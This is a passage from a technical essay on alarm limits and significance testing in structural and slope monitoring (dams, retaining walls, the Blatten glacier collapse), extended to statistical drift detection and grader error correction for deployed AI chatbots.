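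The limits also didn't guard against failure of the wall itself. Endicott points out that a limit on the movement of a wall protects the ground and buildings around the pit. The wall fails by bending too sharply, so it needed a limit on its curvature. The inclinometers already provided the data for this, and their readings showed before the collapse that the wall had bent too far to spring back.

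The struts had only upper limits on force, with the first warning at 50% of the design load. Within an hour of installation, the force in a strut at the lowest level had fallen to 20% of what the builders had applied, and it never rose above 35% of the design load, so it triggered no warning. On the morning of the collapse, when workers could already see steel buckling, the site engineer checked the monitoring computer and was reassured that the forces were below the alarm level. The forces were low because the struts were not supporting the walls as the designers had intended. A minimum limit on the force would have revealed this.

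The exact percentages deserve some caution. The Committee of Inquiry's interim report, *The Incident at the MRT Circle Line Worksite* (2004), states that the contractor and the Land Transport Authority, which owned the project, had relied on strut readings that later proved erroneous. But the buckling of the steel and the sounds of distress that came from the struts for six hours before the collapse did not depend on those readings.

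In its interim report, the committee called for a design review whenever any part of the works exceeds its design level, and for managers with enough experience to suspend work. The Land Transport Authority later hired monitoring contractors directly instead of leaving this to the builder. It also required site staff to report readings above the trigger values immediately to a committee that included senior staff. These changes seem sensible because the builder at Nicoll Highway was under pressure to finish two months' work in one, which gave it a reason to prefer a looser limit.

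### Limits on speed

A mountainside can creep many metres over centuries without collapsing, so its total displacement is a poor guide to when it will fail. Engineers therefore often set alarm limits on its speed. Slopes tend to accelerate before they collapse, because each piece of rock that breaks adds to the load on the rest.

A speed is a displacement divided by the time between two readings, so a longer interval lets a surveyor detect slower movement. If the displacement has a standard deviation of 1.41 millimetres, as in the levelling example, a surveyor could detect only speeds above about 2.8 millimetres a day from readings one day apart. With readings 30 days apart, the critical value falls to about 0.09 millimetres a day, but the result is a monthly average, and the slope could speed up and collapse before the second reading. A monitoring team can use both intervals, with a lower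 limit on the monthly speed and a higher one on the daily speed.

Geologists sometimes also use a slope's acceleration to estimate when it will fail. They plot one divided by the speed, which falls towards zero as the slope speeds up. If a slope moves 10 millimetres on Monday, 12.5 on Tuesday, 16.7 on Wednesday and 25 on Thursday, the plotted values are 0.10, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04. A straight line through them reaches zero on Saturday, the estimated day of failure. Measurements from real slopes seldom fit a straight line this well. Many slopes speed up after heavy rain and then slow down again, so a limit on speed alone can produce false alarms.

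*Alert threshold assessment based on equivalent displacements* proposes distinguishing such episodes from an approaching collapse by checking whether the latest movement departs significantly from the slope's own record. It reports examples of both false alarms and real collapses, but cautions against using the method alone because displacement is only one aspect of a slope's behavior.

### What prompted the evacuation of Blatten

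The Swiss village of Blatten lay below the small Birch Glacier and a peak called the Kleines Nesthorn. On May 28, 2025, the glacier collapsed under fallen rock and buried most of the village, killing one person. EGU's *The Blatten landslide in Switzerland* (2025) recounts that the authorities had evacuated about 300 residents nine days earlier, after a local natural hazards expert noticed a worrying change in the mountain.

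In an interview published by the European Geosciences Union (EGU), a specialist explains that the Kleines Nesthorn used to move a few centimetres a year and that, around May 13, it began to move several metres a day. That is more than ten thousand times faster. As with the embankment that slumped by nearly a metre, the movement was plainly real and beyond any plausible limit.

But no automatic limit seems to have triggered the decision. According to *Alpine communities face uncertain future after 2025 glacier collapse* (2025), an observer for the Swiss avalanche warning service reported a small rockfall on May 14. These observers have other jobs in the area and are trained to watch the slopes. The service then looked at pictures from a camera installed to watch the glacier, which happened to have a good view of the ridge. The pictures showed changes, and further investigation found that a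 major landslide was likely. Mylène Jacquemart, a researcher at ETH Zurich, said there was no "fancy alarm system" and credited clear lines of communication and responsibility.

Other accounts give more credit to the monitoring. WSL, a Swiss federal research institute, states in *What glacier researchers know about the collapse of the Birch Glacier* (2025) that systematic surveillance and the evacuation largely prevented a tragedy. The accounts are compatible. The camera was there because the authorities had watched the glacier since avalanches in the 1990s, but the most precise instrument, a radar that could measure small movements from 4 kilometres away, arrived too late to prompt the evacuation. Geoprevent, which supplied the radar, dates its installation to May 19, the day the village was evacuated, in *Monitoring Kleines Nesthorn, Lötschental* (2026).

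The Watchers' *Rapid glacier movement and landslides at Birch Glacier force evacuation* (2025) reports that the glacier's speed later doubled overnight between May 23 and 24, to more than 4 metres a day. Eos (2025) reports that it had reached 10 metres a day by late on May 26. If officials had waited for a limit of 10 metres a day, they would have had less than two days to empty the village, and the actual evacuation took place over two days.

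The specialist the EGU interviewed had expected the mountain to collapse suddenly, and then expected the glacier to break up gradually in ice avalanches. Instead, a series of rockfalls loaded the glacier with about 4 million cubic metres of rock, and the whole glacier gave way (Jacquemart, Brondex and colleagues, 2026, *Reconstructing the 2025 Nesthorn-Birchgletscher hazard cascade*). An alarm limit designed for one kind of failure can miss another. The residents were safe because officials had evacuated the village, which lay below both the mountain and the glacier, without waiting to learn which would fail.

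Officials could have acted on earlier signs, but these didn't show when the glacier would collapse. Farinotti, Huss and colleagues (2025), in *Fact sheet for the now-collapsed Birchgletscher, Switzerland*, report that the glacier's front had advanced by about 50 metres since 2019, unlike any other glacier in Switzerland, and that the authorities knew this. ESA's *Satellite radars reveal early signs of slope instability* describes a later analysis of satellite data, which found that the slope had shown signs of movement years before the collapse. These changes were real, but evacuating in 2019 would have kept 300 people out of their homes for six years before the glacier fell.

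## What the test and the limit achieve together

Surveyors use a two-stage rule to combine a critical value with an alarm limit. They have used both parts of the rule for decades, but Teunissen, Zaminpardaz and Tiberius (2020) found no published method for calculating how often the whole alarm system fails, and set out to provide one in *On the integrity of deformation monitoring*.

### The rule in formal terms

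The surveyor begins by listing the ways the structure might have moved. For a bridge, the list might include "only the first point has sunk", "only the second point has sunk" and "the whole deck has tilted". Each is a hypothesis about a movement of unknown size, to be tested against the null hypothesis.

If an overall test finds a movement, the surveyor selects the one hypothesis with the largest score, much as in the search for blunders, and estimates the size of that movement. The alarm sounds only if this estimate lies outside a tolerated region from −L to +L, where L is the limit.

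The integrity risk is the probability that no alarm sounds although the true movement exceeds the limit. Teunissen and colleagues show that it has three parts:

integrity risk = P(missed detection) + P(underestimation) + P(wrong identification)

Take a bridge with a limit of 5 millimetres, whose deck tilts so that three points in a row sink by 2, 4 and 6 millimetres. The far end has passed the limit, but the alarm can fail in any of these ways:

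- Missed detection: random error hides the tilt, and the surveyor concludes that nothing has moved.
- Underestimation: the surveyor recognises the tilt but estimates that the far end has sunk by only 4.5 millimetres.
- Wrong identification: the surveyor concludes that only the far point has sunk. Its height has changed by 2 millimetres relative to its neighbour, so the surveyor puts the movement at about 2 millimetres.

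A wrong identification adds to the integrity risk only if it prevents the alarm. If the surveyor picks the wrong hypothesis but the estimate is still above the limit, people are still warned. But if engineers consider only some of the listed movements dangerous, mistaking a dangerous movement for a harmless one prevents the alarm whatever the estimate. Zaminpardaz and Teunissen also warn that a movement that is easy to detect may still be hard to identify.

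### Four points on a bridge

Teunissen and colleagues calculate these probabilities for a line of four points. A crew levels from the first point to the last and back, so it measures each height difference twice per epoch, with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre each time. The first point is a reference point. Any one of the other three may have moved, or the whole line may have tilted about the first. The overall test has a false alarm rate of 1%.

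Missed detection contributes by far the most to the integrity risk in this example. It is most likely when only the end point moves, because that affects two of the six readings in an epoch. A movement of either middle point affects four readings, and a tilt affects all six. With this design, the crew would miss a 3-millimetre movement in about 31% of surveys if a middle point moved, and in about 72% if the end point moved.

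Underestimation matters mainly when the true movement is only slightly above the limit. It becomes the main problem when the limit is large compared with the measurement error. *A risk evaluation method for deformation monitoring systems* (Zaminpardaz, Teunissen and Tiberius, 2020) gives such an example, a network with two points on a dam and four reference points around it. With a limit of 3 centimetres, the crew almost always detects a movement that exceeds the limit, but may still underestimate it. Based on the network's precision, a movement 1 millimetre above the limit would raise no alarm in about 29–38% of surveys, depending on which points moved. For a movement 5 millimetres above the limit, the figure is between 0.3% and 6%.

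### How far to trust the size of a significant movement

Surveyors usually report a significant movement with a 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value in 95% of surveys. They calculate the interval as if they would report the estimate whatever its size, but they report it only if it passes the test, and a small movement passes mostly when random error has enlarged the estimate.

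Teunissen and colleagues found that the stated 95% confidence is too high for small movements. In the four-point example, this happens when the true movement is below 2.6 millimetres for either middle point or 3.8 millimetres for the end point. For a tilt, the threshold is 2.1 millimetres at the first point after the reference point. The far end moves three times as much, so the stated confidence is too high even for a tilt that lowers the far end by 6 millimetres.

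The effect also appears at the point on the dam crest, where the displacement has a standard deviation of 1.41 millimetres and the critical value is 2.8 millimetres. If the true movement is 2 millimetres, the interval contains it in only 91% of the surveys that give a significant result. If the true movement is 1 millimetre, the figure is 74%. If the point has not moved, the figure is zero, because a significant estimate is more than 2.8 millimetres from zero and the interval extends only 2.8 millimetres on either side of the estimate.

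The problem disappears once the true movement exceeds the critical value, so it matters little when monitoring a landslide. It matters a great deal when a surveyor wants to know whether a barely significant movement is close to a limit. Teunissen writes in *How to Control Survey Quality when Estimation and Testing are Combined* (2026) that current quality control methods still ignore this link between testing and estimation.

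### One point needs only one threshold

For a single displacement of known precision, the two-stage rule is simpler than it looks. The alarm sounds if the measured displacement d satisfies both

|d| > 1.96σ and |d| > L

where σ is its standard deviation. Both conditions apply to the same number, so together they amount to

|d| > the larger of 1.96σ and L

If the limit for the point on the crest is 5 millimetres, the surveyor could skip the test and get the same alarms, because every measured movement above 5 millimetres is also above the test's threshold of 2.8 millimetres. The same is true of the earth dam whose limit was half a metre of settlement.

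The test affects the alarm only when the limit is below the critical value. The railway engineers in the previous section wanted a warning when the track rose by 1.8 millimetres, a limit they chose for the sake of the track. If the levelling crew monitored this track, the two-stage rule would in practice raise the warning value to 2.8 millimetres, which depends only on the instrument. For a limit of 1.8 millimetres in either direction, the test would cut the false alarm rate on an unmoved track from 20% to 5%, but it would also cut the chance of a warning after a true rise of 2 millimetres from 56% to 29%.

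Zaminpardaz and colleagues reach a matching result for the integrity risk. When there is one point and the limit is at or below the critical value, underestimation cannot cause a missed alarm, because any movement large enough to be significant is also large enough to set off the alarm. With a higher limit, underestimation can cause most of the missed alarms. If the point on the crest has really sunk by 6 millimetres and the limit is 5, the alarm fails to go off in 24% of surveys. Missed detection accounts for about 1 percentage point of this and underestimation for the other 23.

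A surveyor could also drop the limit and raise an alarm at every significant movement. Zaminpardaz and colleagues note that this reduces the integrity risk but produces more false alarms.

### What the test adds in a network

The test is more useful when a survey covers many points or measures some of them better than others. For example, a dam might have a limit of 5 millimetres everywhere, with measured displacements that have a standard deviation of 1 millimetre at a nearby point and 4 millimetres at a distant one. Without the test, the distant point would set off a false alarm in 21% of comparisons if it never moved. The test reduces that rate to 5% by raising the distant point's threshold to 7.8 millimetres, and leaves the nearby point's threshold at 5. This kind of protection was needed for the radar readings from vegetation at Brumadinho.

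However, the alarm is least sensitive where the measurements are least precise. If the distant point really moved by 7 millimetres, the two-stage rule would miss it in 58% of surveys. A surveyor should therefore tell the engineers which points have a critical value above the limit, since the absence of an alarm at those points is weak evidence of safety.

Testing a whole group of points together also controls the number of false alarms. Suppose a crew measures 100 unmoved points as precisely as the point on the crest, with independent errors and a limit of 3 millimetres. If the crew only compares each point with the limit, it should expect three or four false alarms per epoch. If it first requires a significant result from a 5% test of the whole group, at least 95% of epochs will have none.

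A group test can also reveal a movement too small to be significant at any single point. If ten points each appear to sink by 2 millimetres, none exceeds the critical value of 2.8 millimetres. But the test statistic for the group is 20, above its critical value of 18.3, so the movement is probably real. No alarm sounds if the limit is 5 millimetres, but an engineer can investigate the movement in the third step of the surveying rule, the review of movements below the limit.

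### Significant and above the limit

Neither stage of the two-stage rule tests whether the true movement exceeds the limit. The significance test compares the movement with zero, and the second stage compares the measured size with the limit without allowing for measurement error.

Suppose the point on the crest appears to have sunk by 5.1 millimetres, just above the limit of 5. This is 3.6 standard deviations from zero, a significant change, so the point has almost certainly moved. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 7.9 millimetres, so the movement is not significantly above the limit. Based on the readings alone, there is only about a 53% chance that the true movement exceeds 5 millimetres.

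People who check products and instruments against legal limits have the same problem. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology, calls a direct comparison with the limit "simple acceptance". It says the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50% when the measured value is very close to the limit. The guide also describes how to move the decision threshold away from the limit to reduce either kind of error, though this increases the other.

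Traffic police raise the threshold. In one of the guide's examples, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a standard uncertainty of 2%. An officer who wants to be 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding should issue a ticket only at a measured speed of about 107 km/h or more. A manufacturer that must show that a part is small enough lowers the threshold, and accepts only parts that measure comfortably below the maximum.

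### Three rules for the same limit

For the point on the crest, a margin that gives 95% confidence in one direction is 1.645 × 1.41 = 2.3 millimetres. With a limit of 5 millimetres, the surveyor can choose between three rules:

- raise an alarm unless there is 95% confidence that the movement is within the limit, which means at 2.7 millimetres;
- use the two-stage rule, which means at 5.0 millimetres;
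- raise an alarm only with 95% confidence that the movement exceeds the limit, which means at 7.3 millimetres.

The table gives the probability of an alarm under each rule.

| True movement | Confidence of safety (2.7 mm) | Two-stage rule (5.0 mm) | Confidence of exceedance (7.3 mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 mm | 6% | 0.04% | Almost zero |
| 2 mm | 32% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 4 mm | 83% | 24% | 1% |
| 5 mm | 95% | 50% | 5% |
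| 6 mm | 99% | 76% | 17% |
| 8 mm | Over 99.9% | 98% | 68% |

An alarm is false when the true movement is 4 millimetres, and silence is a missed alarm when it is 6 millimetres. The two-stage rule makes each mistake 24% of the time. Raising an alarm unless the survey shows with confidence that the movement is within the limit cuts missed alarms at 6 millimetres to 1%, but gives a false alarm in 83% of surveys when the true movement is 4 millimetres. Raising an alarm only when the survey shows with confidence that the movement exceeds the limit nearly eliminates false alarms, but misses a movement of 6 millimetres 83% of the time and one of 8 millimetres about a third of the time.

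Under the confidence-of-safety rule, the alarm can sound for a movement that is not significant, since 2.7 millimetres is slightly below the critical value of 2.8. This is reasonable because failing to show that a dam has moved does not show that it has stayed within its limit. The two numbers are close only by coincidence. With a standard deviation of 0.2 millimetres, the critical value would be 0.4, while the three alarm thresholds would be 4.7, 5.0 and 5.3.

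These rules also differ in their worst case. Nobody knows the true movement, so Zaminpardaz and colleagues suggest considering the largest integrity risk that any movement beyond the limit could produce. For one point, the risk is largest when the true movement is barely above the limit. The alarm then fails to sound in 5% of surveys under the confidence-of-safety rule, 50% under the two-stage rule and 95% under the confidence-of-exceedance rule. An engineer who wants a low worst-case risk must therefore set the alarm threshold below the limit. Changing the significance level of the test from 5% to 1% would make no difference here, because the critical value would still be below 5 millimetres.

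### Choosing a rule by its consequences

Zhang and Neumann (2014), in *Utility Theory as a Method to Minimise the Risk in Deformation Analysis*, criticise surveyors for basing test decisions on probabilities alone, without considering the consequences of each possible mistake. Their earlier article, *Risk assessment for slope monitoring* (2013), takes those consequences into account for an unstable mountainside in Austria. The worse a missed alarm would be compared with a false one, the more readily the surveyor should reject the hypothesis that the slope is stable.

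Applied to an alarm limit, their formula means that the surveyor should raise an alarm when

P(true movement exceeds the limit) > F / (F + M)

where F is the extra cost of a false alarm and M the extra cost of a missed one. If both cost the same, the alarm should sound at a probability of 50%, which is what the two-stage rule does when the limit is above the critical value. The confidence-of-safety rule, with its threshold of 5%, suits a missed alarm that costs 19 times as much as a false one. The confidence-of-exceedance rule suits the reverse.

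This calculation treats the readings as the only evidence. If the dam has hardly moved in 30 years, a sudden movement of more than 5 millimetres is less likely than a single survey suggests. Muddy water below the dam would make such a movement more likely.

For a dam above a town, confidence of safety seems the right standard, and 95% may be too low. If a missed alarm is 999 times as bad as a false one, the alarm should sound when the probability of exceedance reaches 0.1%. The threshold for the point on the crest would then be 0.6 millimetres, and about two thirds of surveys would raise an alarm even if the dam had not moved. People would soon ignore such an alarm. The survey is too imprecise for this limit, and the two-stage rule would not have revealed that.

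Requiring confidence that the limit has been exceeded is appropriate when the response itself does serious harm or when someone has to prove a breach. An owner who wants to demolish a building because it has moved too far, or to make a contractor pay for the damage, needs more than an even chance of being right.

The two-stage rule works well when an alarm only leads someone to repeat a measurement, or when the measurement error is small compared with the limit. OIML describes a practice for checking measuring instruments that allows a direct comparison only if twice the standard deviation is at most a third of the limit. For a limit of 5 millimetres, the standard deviation could be at most 0.83 millimetres, so the levelling crew's 1.41 millimetres would be too large.

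It is also the right choice if the engineers have already allowed for measurement error in the limit. In the levee example, they lowered the limit by 5 centimetres to allow for instrument error. A surveyor who then subtracted another margin would count the same error twice.

A surveyor can postpone the decision on whether to raise an alarm. The crew could treat anything below 2.7 millimetres as safe and anything above 7.3 as an alarm, and measure again in between. Teunissen (2024), in *On the optimality of DIA-estimators*, formalises a similar option for choosing between hypotheses. The designer assigns a penalty to each wrong decision and another to indecision. The best procedure never decides if indecision carries no penalty, and always decides if indecision is penalised as heavily as a mistake.

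The crew can repeat only the current epoch's measurements, so the first epoch's error of 1 millimetre stays in every comparison. Even with endless repeats, the standard deviation of the displacement would not fall below 1 millimetre, and the undecided zone would still run from 3.4 to 6.6 millimetres.

### When the required accuracy becomes the limit

Surveyors do not always separate the test from the limit. Hamilton (2012), in *Dam Deformation Surveying*, describes surveys of dams and locks for the US Army Corps of Engineers in the Pittsburgh area. On one earth dam, the crew used satellite positioning to measure 13 pins in six surveys between 2006 and 2012, and compared the positions with those from 2005. The largest difference across the line of the dam was about 13 millimetres. Hamilton compares this with the Corps' required accuracy of 20–30 millimetres for such dams and concludes that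 the movement "is under the threshold".

But a required accuracy is the largest error that a survey is allowed to have. It is neither the error the crew achieved nor the movement the dam can tolerate, so comparing a measured movement with it cannot show whether the dam really moved or whether the movement is dangerous. The comparison also lets larger movements pass when surveys are allowed to be less accurate. If the Corps relaxed its accuracy requirement to 50 millimetres, a movement of 40 millimetres would pass.

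To tell whether the 13 millimetres are real movement, we have to compare them with the precision of the surveys. Hamilton's crew designed the surveys to locate each pin to within 10 millimetres at 95% confidence. If this figure applies to a single direction, the critical value for the difference between two surveys is 14.1 millimetres, and the movement is not significant. If it is the radius of a circle around each pin, the critical value in one direction is 11.3 millimetres, and the movement is significant. Even then, the 13 millimetres are the largest of many differences, and keeping the overall false alarm rate at 5% for 13 independent pins in one survey would raise the critical value to about 17 millimetres.

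Whether 13 millimetres would matter depends on the dam. Hamilton's figure is close to the 12.7 millimetres at which the Corps later had engineers evaluate a surface point, but that limit applies to a change between readings, and this movement may have built up slowly since 2005. The dam may well have been safe, but showing this would require a limit set for that dam.

For a concrete dam, Hamilton plots the displacements with 95% error bars of 2 millimetres. This presentation is better because an engineer can see roughly which movements are larger than the noise and then compare them with a limit suited to the dam.

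## Turning AI outputs into something that can be tested

A dam survey measures displacement in millimetres, with a precision the surveyor can calculate. A chatbot produces text, so someone has to decide what to count before a company can test the output or set a limit on it. That choice largely determines which problems the monitoring can find.

There is little agreed guidance on how to turn AI outputs into something that can be tested. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held in 2025. Participants asked how to establish baselines and complained of a shortage of reliable labels to check outputs against. One said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how".

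### What to measure instead of displacement

Inputs, such as the length, language or topic of users' questions, are the easiest things to measure because a computer can record them without judging the answers. Banks do something similar when they monitor scorecards, the models that predict which borrowers will default. As du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) explain in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, a bank may have to wait 12 months to see who defaults. In the meantime, it checks whether new applicants still resemble the people whose records it used to build the model.

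Engineers who monitor AI systems have the same difficulty. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, notes that correct labels are often unavailable once a system is in use, so engineers watch for shifts in inputs or predictions instead. But a shift in the inputs can be harmless, such as a rush of questions about late parcels every December. The answers can also become wrong while the inputs stay the same, as when a company shortens its refund period from 60 days to 30 but its chatbot still tells customers they have 60.

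A company can also compute statistics on the outputs, such as the average length of an answer or the share of questions the chatbot refuses. These are closer to what users experience, but an average can hide changes that cancel out. Du Pisanie and colleagues simulate a bank whose applicants change in two ways, one raising the risk of default and the other lowering it, so the average risk hardly changes. Likewise, a chatbot's refusal rate could stay at 10% while it began to refuse harmless medical questions and stopped refusing dangerous ones.

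The company wants to know the failure rate, but measuring it depends on the judgement of an unreliable grader. The company can measure the length of its users' questions almost perfectly but would learn little about harm from this, so it will probably need both measures.

### When the outlier is the event

All these quantities summarise many outputs, so they can reveal a shift in a rate but not a single bad answer. If a chatbot told one user to take ten times the safe dose of a medicine, the day's flags in the opening example would rise from about 100 to 101, far too small a change for a test on the rate to detect. The company has to search for such answers individually, so engineers treat outlier detection and drift detection as separate tasks.

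A surveyor monitoring a dam who finds one reading 8 millimetres away from the others treats it as a measurement blunder, repeats the run and discards the odd value, because a dam doesn't move 8 millimetres and back between two runs. An odd answer from a chatbot shouldn't be discarded, because it may be what the company is looking for and a user has already read it.

Repeating the question doesn't settle the matter either, because an AI system can respond differently to the same input, as Rao and colleagues point out. If the chatbot gives the right dose the next ten times, the company learns something about how often the error occurs, but the earlier answer was still wrong.

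Some odd outputs are what surveyors call blunders. A logging fault may have cut off half of an answer, or the grader may have misread a joke. The procedure at Wolf Creek Dam, where staff treated an alarming reading as correct until they had checked it, seems a better model than data snooping. The alarm limit for answers that could kill someone is a single occurrence. The company only needs to check whether the chatbot really gave the answer, not whether the rate of such answers has risen significantly.

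### A limit without a significance test

To detect a shift in a distribution, banks and many AI engineers use the population stability index. They sort the data into bins and compare the share in each bin now, Pⱼ, with its share in the baseline, qⱼ:

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

The index is zero if the shares are identical. Suppose that in a chatbot's first month 50% of questions concern billing, 30% delivery and 20% returns. If the shares later become 40%, 30% and 30%, the index is 0.06. If they become 30%, 30% and 40%, the index is 0.24.

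Edward Lewis, who wrote an introduction to credit scoring in 1994, suggested that a bank need not act when the index is below 0.10, should investigate between 0.10 and 0.25, and may have to rebuild its model above 0.25. A single cut-off of 0.2 is also common. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, object that Lewis's numbers are not tied to any defined size of shift and ignore sampling error. Users of the index apply the same cut-off to loans and chatbots, whereas engineers set a limit for a dam by working back from a way it could fail.

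Used this way, the index has an alarm limit but no significance test, and it produces false alarms in small batches. If n outputs are sorted into k bins and nothing has changed, n × PSI roughly follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, so the index averages about (k − 1)/n. For 50 outputs in ten bins, that average is 0.18, just below the usual cut-off. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million unchanged datasets for each of several sample sizes, with ten equally likely bins. The index reached 0.25 in 24% of datasets of 50 records, in 0.9% of datasets of 100, and almost never in datasets of 200.

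A significance test would remove most of these false alarms. With ten bins, the 5% critical value is about 16.9/n, which is 0.34 for 50 outputs and 0.08 for 200. The two-stage rule would sound an alarm above the larger of this value and 0.2, so the test raises the limit only for batches of fewer than about 85 outputs.

Potgieter and colleagues also criticise the index for missing real shifts in large samples. When they simulated a shift with a true index of 0.1, a limit of 0.25 raised an alarm in 55% of datasets of 50 records but in only 0.03% of datasets of 500. However, a shift of 0.1 is below that limit and should not raise an alarm. If a shift of that size matters, the company needs a lower limit, whatever its sample size.

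### A significance test without a limit

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has the opposite weakness. It compares two sets of numbers, such as the lengths of a chatbot's answers in two months. For every length x, the analyst calculates the share of answers that are no longer than x in each month, F(x) and G(x). The test statistic is the largest gap between them:

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

Suppose 40% of answers had at most 100 words in the first month and 46% do in the second, and the gap is smaller at every other length. Then D is 0.06. With n answers in each month, the 5% critical value is about 1.36 × √(2/n). This is 0.086 for 500 answers and 0.043 for 2,000, so the same change is significant only in the larger sample. For a million answers, the critical value is 0.002. (The test needs values with a natural order, so it doesn't suit categories such as billing and delivery.)

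The critical value depends on the sample size and the significance level, not on how large a change must be to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose customers were 50% male when it built its model and are 50.5% male now. With 100,000 records, a difference this large would arise by chance only 0.15% of the time. The shift is almost certainly real, but they expect most practitioners to consider it trivial.

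A popular chatbot can produce samples this large. Suppose it refuses 10.0% of a million requests in one month and 10.1% of a million in the next. If the requests are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 1,000,000), or 0.042 percentage points. The 0.1-point rise is 2.4 standard deviations, which is significant at the 5% level. A company that had set a limit of one percentage point would rightly raise no alarm, though a reviewer might still check who received the extra 1,000 refusals.

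### Thirty days in which nothing changed

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) compared both methods with three others in a simulation of daily monitoring. Singh used about 30,000 records from the Adult Income dataset, which describes people by 14 features such as age. On each of 30 simulated days, Singh drew a random batch from these records and compared it with the reference data. The underlying data had not changed, so every alarm was false. In a second experiment, Singh gradually shifted the ages by up to 20 years and counted the days on which each method detected the drift.

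Two of the other methods, maximum mean discrepancy and least-squares density difference, compare all the features at once. The last method, adversarial validation, trains a classifier to tell new records from old ones and raises an alarm if the classifier does clearly better than guessing. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Method | False alarm days in 30, batches of 50 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 150 | Batches of 200 | Share of drift days detected, 20-year shift, batches of 200 |
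|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index, cut-off 0.2 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 84% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 90% |
| Least-squares density difference | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 74% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 46% |

The index gave a false alarm every day with batches of 50, but fewer than two a month with batches of 200. Maximum mean discrepancy gave hardly any false alarms, but it also failed to detect any of the shifts.

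The result for batches of 50 fits the theory if an alarm on any feature counts. Each of the 14 features would have about a 35% chance of exceeding 0.2, so at least one would do so on more than 99% of days. But the same calculation gives only about seven alarm days for batches of 100, and Singh found 29. Rare categories may explain the difference. A category that makes up 1% of the reference data will be missing from 37% of batches of 100, and the formula then gives infinity. Software often avoids this by replacing the zero with a small number, but if that number is 0.0001, each missing category of that size still adds about 0.05 to the index.

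Other results are harder to explain. Singh also ran three of the methods with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Singh writes that this substantially reduced false alarms with some loss of sensitivity, but the false alarm tables give identical numbers with and without the correction, and the paper reports no detection rates for the corrected tests. It also gives the corrected level as 0.007, although 0.05 divided by 14 is 0.0036. A test at the 5% level should give a false alarm on about 1.5 days in 30, and more if each feature has its own test. Singh reports between 0 and 0.4 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, so it was probably not running at the stated level.

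The experiment also used only one dataset, which contains no AI outputs. The finding that the index fails in small batches is credible because the simulations by Potgieter and colleagues support it. The ranking of the other methods is much less certain. A batch size of 200 is not safe in general, because the number of false alarms also depends on the number of bins and features.

### The grader as an instrument

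A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes.

In the opening example, the grader caught 50 of the chatbot's 250 failures, a sensitivity of 20%, and passed 9,700 of its 9,750 acceptable answers, a specificity of 99.5%. The share of outputs that a grader flags, f, depends on both numbers and on the true failure rate r:

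f = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for r gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

r = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the chatbot, f is 1% and the formula gives 2.5%, the true rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the correction to AI models that grade other models' answers. In its simulations, the usual 95% confidence interval for the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true value, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

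Rare failures are much harder to measure. Suppose a chatbot fails once in 10,000 answers, and the grader has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. A million answers contain 100 failures, of which the grader flags 90. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 acceptable answers, or 9,999. Fewer than 1% of the 10,089 flagged answers are actual failures.

If the chatbot became twice as dangerous, the number of flags would rise by only 89, less than the random variation in the count. But if the grader's specificity fell from 99% to 98.9%, perhaps after an update, the number would rise by about 1,000, and a significance test would show a clear change even though only the grader had changed.

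The correction helps little here because it requires an extremely accurate figure for specificity. If the company believes the figure is 99% but the true figure is 98.9%, the corrected failure rate is 12 times the true rate. If the true figure is 99.1%, the corrected rate is negative.

A grader that is too inaccurate to measure the failure rate can still be useful for finding individual failures. People who read all 10,089 flagged answers will find 90 of the 100 failures, but they should expect to find only one in the same number of answers chosen at random.

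### What the correction costs

A company can estimate its grader's sensitivity and specificity by having people label some of the outputs. This adds uncertainty, because a small set of labels gives only a rough estimate. Lee and colleagues use this formula for the variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [f(1 − f)/n + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here Se is the sensitivity, Sp is the specificity, n is the number of outputs graded, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of outputs that people labelled as failures and as acceptable.

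Suppose a grader flags 500 of 10,000 answers. Tests on 200 known failures and 800 acceptable answers put its sensitivity at 80% and its specificity at 98%. The corrected failure rate is 3.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.5% to 5.2%. A company that ignored the grader's errors would report 5.0%, give or take 0.4 points, which is too high and has too narrow a margin. Grading a million answers would only shrink the corrected rate's margin from 1.3 points to 1.2, because most of the uncertainty comes from estimating specificity with 800 labels. A company following the allocation rule that Lee and colleagues derive would label about six acceptable answers for every failure.

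*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how few labels such a correction may rest on. An AI model judged whether remarks by different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar, for 65,704 pairs. Its specificity was estimated at 96.8% because it got 91 of 94 hand-labelled pairs right, but anything from about 91% to 99% is plausible. This uncertainty is tolerable if the true rate is around 30%, but it would be larger than the rate itself if that were 1%.

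If people have to label outputs anyway, a company could also skip the AI grader and estimate the failure rate from the human labels alone. A grader saves labour only if it is accurate enough for the task. Lee and colleagues compared the two approaches on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer. None of the seven AI graders they tested would have given a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels used directly. On an easier benchmark, one AI grader would have.

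### Old labels and new models

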